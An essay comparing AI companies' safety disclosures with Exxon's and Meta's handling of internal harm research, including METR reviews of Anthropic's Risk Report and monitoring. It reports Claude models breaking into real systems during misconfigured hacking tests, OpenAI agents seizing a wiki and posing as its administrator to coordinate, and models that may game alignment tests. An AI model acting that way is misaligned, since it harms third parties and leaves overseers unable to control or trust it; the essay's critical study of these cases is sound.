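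The book's weakness is that it sometimes describes a campaign where there may have been an honest disagreement. In 1983 William Nierenberg, another founder of the Marshall Institute, chaired a National Academy report that recommended research over immediate action on carbon dioxide. Oreskes and Conway say he played down the danger for political reasons. His son Nicolas and two co-authors examined the committee's papers and argued in a history journal in 2010 that the report reflected the members' actual views. Nicolas is not an impartial judge of his father, but the committee's papers are good evidence, and many well-informed people in 1983 did favor waiting. The objection does not apply to Seitz's work for the tobacco industry or his attack on Santer.

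### Executives who announce the danger

Exxon's executives played down a danger that their own scientists had described, whereas the heads of frontier AI companies have publicly warned about AI's risks. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei now cites the cigarette makers as an example of what to avoid.

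Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that scrutinizes automated systems, argues that AI companies' warnings of extinction serve the same purpose as the older denials. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), he writes that cigarette makers held off regulation by asking for more evidence of present harm, while AI companies do it by shifting attention to future harm. In early 2023, he writes, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the makers of such powerful systems could control them.

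Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly timing and inconsistency. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new language models, but none of them paused. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning about extinction in a speech that also praised the American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril thinks the companies probably noticed how well the story worked, and he does not claim that they held a secret meeting.

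But if the aim was to make people forget about present harms, it doesn't seem to have worked on the public. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Legislators may react differently, although the AI Act still became law in 2024 with rules on AI in hiring and lending. Concern about existential risk is also older than the companies' lobbying, and many who share it, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have no AI company to protect.

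Amodei replied to a different critic in a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He lists things Anthropic did for safety that lost it money or political goodwill, including supporting California's SB 53 and strictly filtering biological questions. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported in 2026 that they had slowed part of their training to improve safety, which they would have had little reason to do if they only wanted a distraction.

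A sincere warning can still be useful to the company that gives it. Kayser-Bril's argument is strongest as a narrower point about attention. An executive who speaks often and frankly about extinction can look candid while the company says nothing about whether its chatbot harms lonely users.

### Misalignment has no agreed measure

Supran and his colleagues could check the accuracy of Exxon's forecasts because temperature has a unit and anyone can measure it. The AI risk that executives talk about most is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and there is no comparable way to measure it.

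Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls the science of losing control over AI "nascent" and says even that is generous. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. She considers the companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove.

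The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the more detailed attempts by an AI company to assess its own risks. It divides its argument into numbered claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment the company has not noticed is "very unlikely". It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behavior during a test weaker evidence of alignment. The "very unlikely" estimate may be honest, but no one will be able to check it in forty years the way we can check Exxon's forecast of 0.20°C of warming per decade.

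In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

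The reviewers had read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the closest AI counterpart so far to the gap that Supran and Oreskes found at ExxonMobil, because someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured. There may be a good reason to withhold such examples, since a list of what the monitoring misses could help someone evade it. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither.

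Anthropic used that right more heavily the following month, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the redactions and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Readers know that Anthropic removed evidence, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

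The lack of a measure also makes it harder to accuse an AI company of manufacturing doubt. Raymond disputed a result that his own scientists and most others had reached. An AI executive who says that nobody knows how likely misalignment is may just be describing the state of the field. Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators produce far more evidence and publish as much as they can.

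### Anthropic's hacking incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems three times during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had misconfigured them, and the systems the models attacked were real. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

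The follow-up, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), makes the company look worse than the first announcement did. Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed this only in August, while gathering material for METR. The missing set contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. It notified everyone affected.

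ExxonMobil's advertisements contain nothing comparable to Anthropic's criticism of its own models. Although the setup was faulty, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted signs that the systems were real and pressed on recklessly with their task. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic's earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), had named "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as failings of the models.

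Anthropic was less frank with Congress. Mowshowitz recounts that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized the company for a letter that described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from that statement, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Like ExxonMobil, Anthropic told an outside audience something more comforting than its own analysis supported. But ExxonMobil did so for years, and outsiders had to compare the documents to show it, whereas Anthropic published the analysis that contradicts its letter.

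Disclosure also varies between companies. In another incident, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together. Some posed as its administrator. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, reports that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for months before the public did.

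## Facebook's research on teenagers and its use in court

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company in May 2021. She gave them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and The Wall Street Journal (2021), which used them that September for a series called the Facebook Files. One article covered the company's research on how teenagers felt about Instagram, which Facebook owns, and quoted a slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

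Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, had been more reassuring in public. Discussing children's mental health at a congressional hearing that March, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said research showed that using social apps to connect with people can have benefits. In May the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Academics and lawmakers had asked for the company's research but had not received it.

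### Who answered the surveys

Two weeks after the article appeared, Facebook released two of the slide decks with its own annotations. One, from October 2019, combined a survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers with interviews and focus groups. The 40 teenagers in the focus groups were selected because they had reported bad experiences. The other, from November 2019, covered Instagram users aged 13 and over in six countries.

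The "one in three" figure comes from the November survey, which asked each person six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about hard experiences in the past 30 days. People who said yes to any of them then answered more questions about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, fewer than 150 teenage girls reached the questions on body image.

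The figure therefore describes only girls who already had body image problems. Among them, 22 percent said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference, which leaves about a third who said it made the problem worse. Even if the 150 girls had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 40 percent. The sample was not random, and the researchers did not adjust for people who ignored the survey.

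Another widely repeated finding has an even weaker basis. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British and 6 percent of the American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook explained in its notes on the October deck that these percentages represent 16 people in total. The calculation left out everyone who said none of their problems began on Instagram, which roughly doubled the result. Facebook put the share of all surveyed teenagers at about 1 percent, although 16 out of 2,605 is closer to 0.6 percent.

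Outside researchers had larger studies than Facebook's. Michigan Public (2021) contrasted Facebook's slides, which were not peer-reviewed, with a peer-reviewed study of 2,100 participants by the psychologist Candice Odgers. Odgers described decades of research on young people and media as "mostly null", meaning it had found few links between media use and well-being.

### What self-reports can show

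A girl who says Instagram made her feel worse is comparing her actual mood with a guess about how she would have felt without it. The surveys included only Instagram users, so nobody could compare her with similar girls who did not use it. Teenagers who were unhappy with their lives also rated other influences on them less favorably, so they may have blamed Instagram partly because they were unhappy.

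One slide about the focus groups described teenagers' complaints that Instagram caused anxiety and depression as "unprompted", but the interviewers' guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

Facebook's head of research made several of these points in the company's reply, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). Raychoudhury also stressed that on 11 of 12 issues, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Among those who had felt lonely, 51 percent said it made things better and 13 percent said it made them worse. This is a fair correction to the headlines, but like the figures it answers, it depends on teenagers being able to judge reliably how Instagram affects them.

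A product that harms only a small share of its users may still be unsafe. Mosseri told The Wall Street Journal that some of the problems might not be widespread but that their impact on people "may be huge". The slides gave Facebook good reason to suspect that Instagram harmed some vulnerable girls, but the company needed an experiment to find out whether it did.

### Project Mercury

In 2020, Facebook's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, according to a court filing by American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. The study examined what happened when people deactivated Facebook for a week. Internal documents quoted in the filing reported that people who did so felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

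The school districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and did not disclose the result. Managers said the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. A researcher objected that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that if Meta stayed silent, it would resemble the tobacco industry "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and keeping the information to itself.

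Reuters reported the filing in November 2025. In *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, Horwitz (2025) wrote that the study also covered Instagram and that staff had assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that it was valid. The later Reuters text published by Insurance Journal as *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) omits both details.

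Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". The underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared, and Meta was trying to have them struck from the record.

The objection about method has some merit. People know when they are taking a break from Facebook, so those who have read that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. But researchers can try to measure the effect of such expectations, for instance by asking people about them beforehand. If the filing is accurate, Meta distrusted its result and chose not to run a better test.

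Outsiders could run such experiments too. In 2020 the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues published a study in which they paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Participants' well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Meta worked with Allcott and other academics on a much larger deactivation study before the 2020 election. That study, published in 2025, found a smaller improvement. Meta therefore did not keep all such research secret, and outsiders could also discover Mercury's general finding.

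The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. They describe Mercury as a study of Facebook users, so Meta could defend a narrow answer about girls on Instagram. Meta would find it much harder to defend giving Congress the impression that it had never found evidence of harm.

### Lawyers and the virtual reality studies

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that company lawyers had interfered with research on children in virtual reality. The Washington Post had just reported allegations from them and other researchers that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed such studies. The researchers said the lawyers became more involved after Haugen's disclosures.

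Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother through a Meta headset. Sattizahn said managers ordered the team to delete the recording and notes. Lawyers had also suggested conducting sensitive research under attorney-client privilege, which can protect communications with a lawyer from discovery. Cigarette companies' lawyers had similarly controlled which studies the industry funded and published.

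Meta called the account a false narrative built from selected documents. It said it had never banned research on young people and that, since the start of 2022, it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on subjects including youth safety and well-being. That figure shows the division was still doing research, but not which questions the lawyers removed.

### The verdicts and the settlement

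Jurors in two states ruled against Meta in March 2026 after seeing internal company documents. New Mexico had accused Meta of misleading the public about children's safety and failing to protect children from sexual predators, and a jury there imposed $375 million in penalties. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said their apps had harmed her mental health as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 percent of the harm.

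Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. New Mexico also claimed that Meta had created a public nuisance, and a court can order changes to a product under such a claim. That claim went to a judge without a jury. In August, Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion. A separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico concerns privacy, not the research on teenagers.

### Do these losses discourage research?

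After the March verdicts, CNBC and the technology policy blog Techdirt both discussed the worry that companies would learn not to study harm. A company that studies its product creates documents, which plaintiffs obtain through discovery and jurors read as proof that it knew about the harm. A competitor that did no such research has no comparable documents to hand over. The school districts' filing fits this pattern, since its allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat were mostly less detailed than those against Meta. AI companies could draw the same lesson while they are still deciding what to measure.

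Meta was reluctant to research its products' effects even before the verdicts. Brian Boland, a vice president who left Facebook in 2020, told the New York Times in 2021 that the company's leaders did not want to invest in understanding the effects of its main products or give outsiders the data to do so. If Boland is right, fear of lawsuits cannot fully explain Meta's reluctance.

A company gains less by staying ignorant of its products' dangers because failure-to-warn law also covers dangers it should have known about. The leading example is *Borel v. Fibreboard*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1973. Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, had become ill after decades of handling asbestos. The court held that the manufacturers were expected to know what an expert in their field would know, and that they had a duty to test their products. Some of them had argued that they could not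 have foreseen the danger to workers like Borel, but none had tested how their products affected those workers.

Still, a company that hasn't studied its product's harms can owe less in damages. Punitive damages in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud, and internal studies that a company ignored help to provide it. A company that merely should have known of the harm might have owed the Los Angeles plaintiff only the $3 million in compensatory damages. A plaintiff must also show what reasonable testing would have found, which is difficult if only the defendant has the data. Courts are still working out how product liability applies to software, although a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed in 2025.

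One remedy is to require companies to do the research. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess every year whether they endanger users' mental health or children's rights, to undergo independent audits and to publish reports. It also gives approved researchers a right to request data. Under such a law, a company gains much less by avoiding research, because skipping the assessment is itself a violation. The company can still write a shallow assessment, so the audits and data access matter more than the annual report. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks, but not how their chatbots affect ordinary users.

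### OpenAI's economic research and the gap on children

The closest AI parallel to the complaints at Meta concerns jobs. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. The economist Tom Cunningham, who had left OpenAI that September, wrote in a parting message that the economic research team faced a conflict between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

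Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. A spokesman told Wired that the team's work helps the public understand the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. Nobody has produced a finished study that OpenAI buried. The allegation concerns which subjects and conclusions the company welcomed, so it is weaker than the one about Mercury. Outside economists can also study employment without OpenAI's help, although they cannot see how people use ChatGPT at work.

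OpenAI has published unwelcome results about mental health. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab released a four-week experiment with 981 adults, in which those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people.

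Neither result is much evidence about children. Research on how chatbots affect child development consists largely of surveys and short studies, which cannot show what years of use do to a child's friendships or language. Some of this gap was unavoidable, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and nobody could yet have followed its young users through adolescence. But AI companies have chat records and some information about users' ages, so they could start long-term studies much more easily than a university could. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but only the company can see what a million teenagers have typed into it, and outside researchers had the same problem with Instagram.

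### What evaluators can see and publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. It wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

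METR's six staff at Anthropic have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it could when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed its risk report under earlier terms, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR may disclose that the company has removed something and whether its conclusions depended on it.

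OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* stated that the nonprofit's access was not comparable to an employee's. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether it may see more.

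In the pilot, Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. But Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the board committee that oversees safety will receive the full findings.

Apollo's six-person team has four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

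Under that rule, an evaluator who heard a Meta researcher insist that Mercury's result was valid could not have reported the remark without Meta's confirmation or independent evidence. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

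Even with Anthropic's broader access, the public still has to rely on METR's word. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked about the redactions in METR's report on AI-accelerated research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full version, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether its models behave as intended during training and internal use. An evaluator could complete any of them without learning whether the company has studied how ChatGPT affects teenagers.
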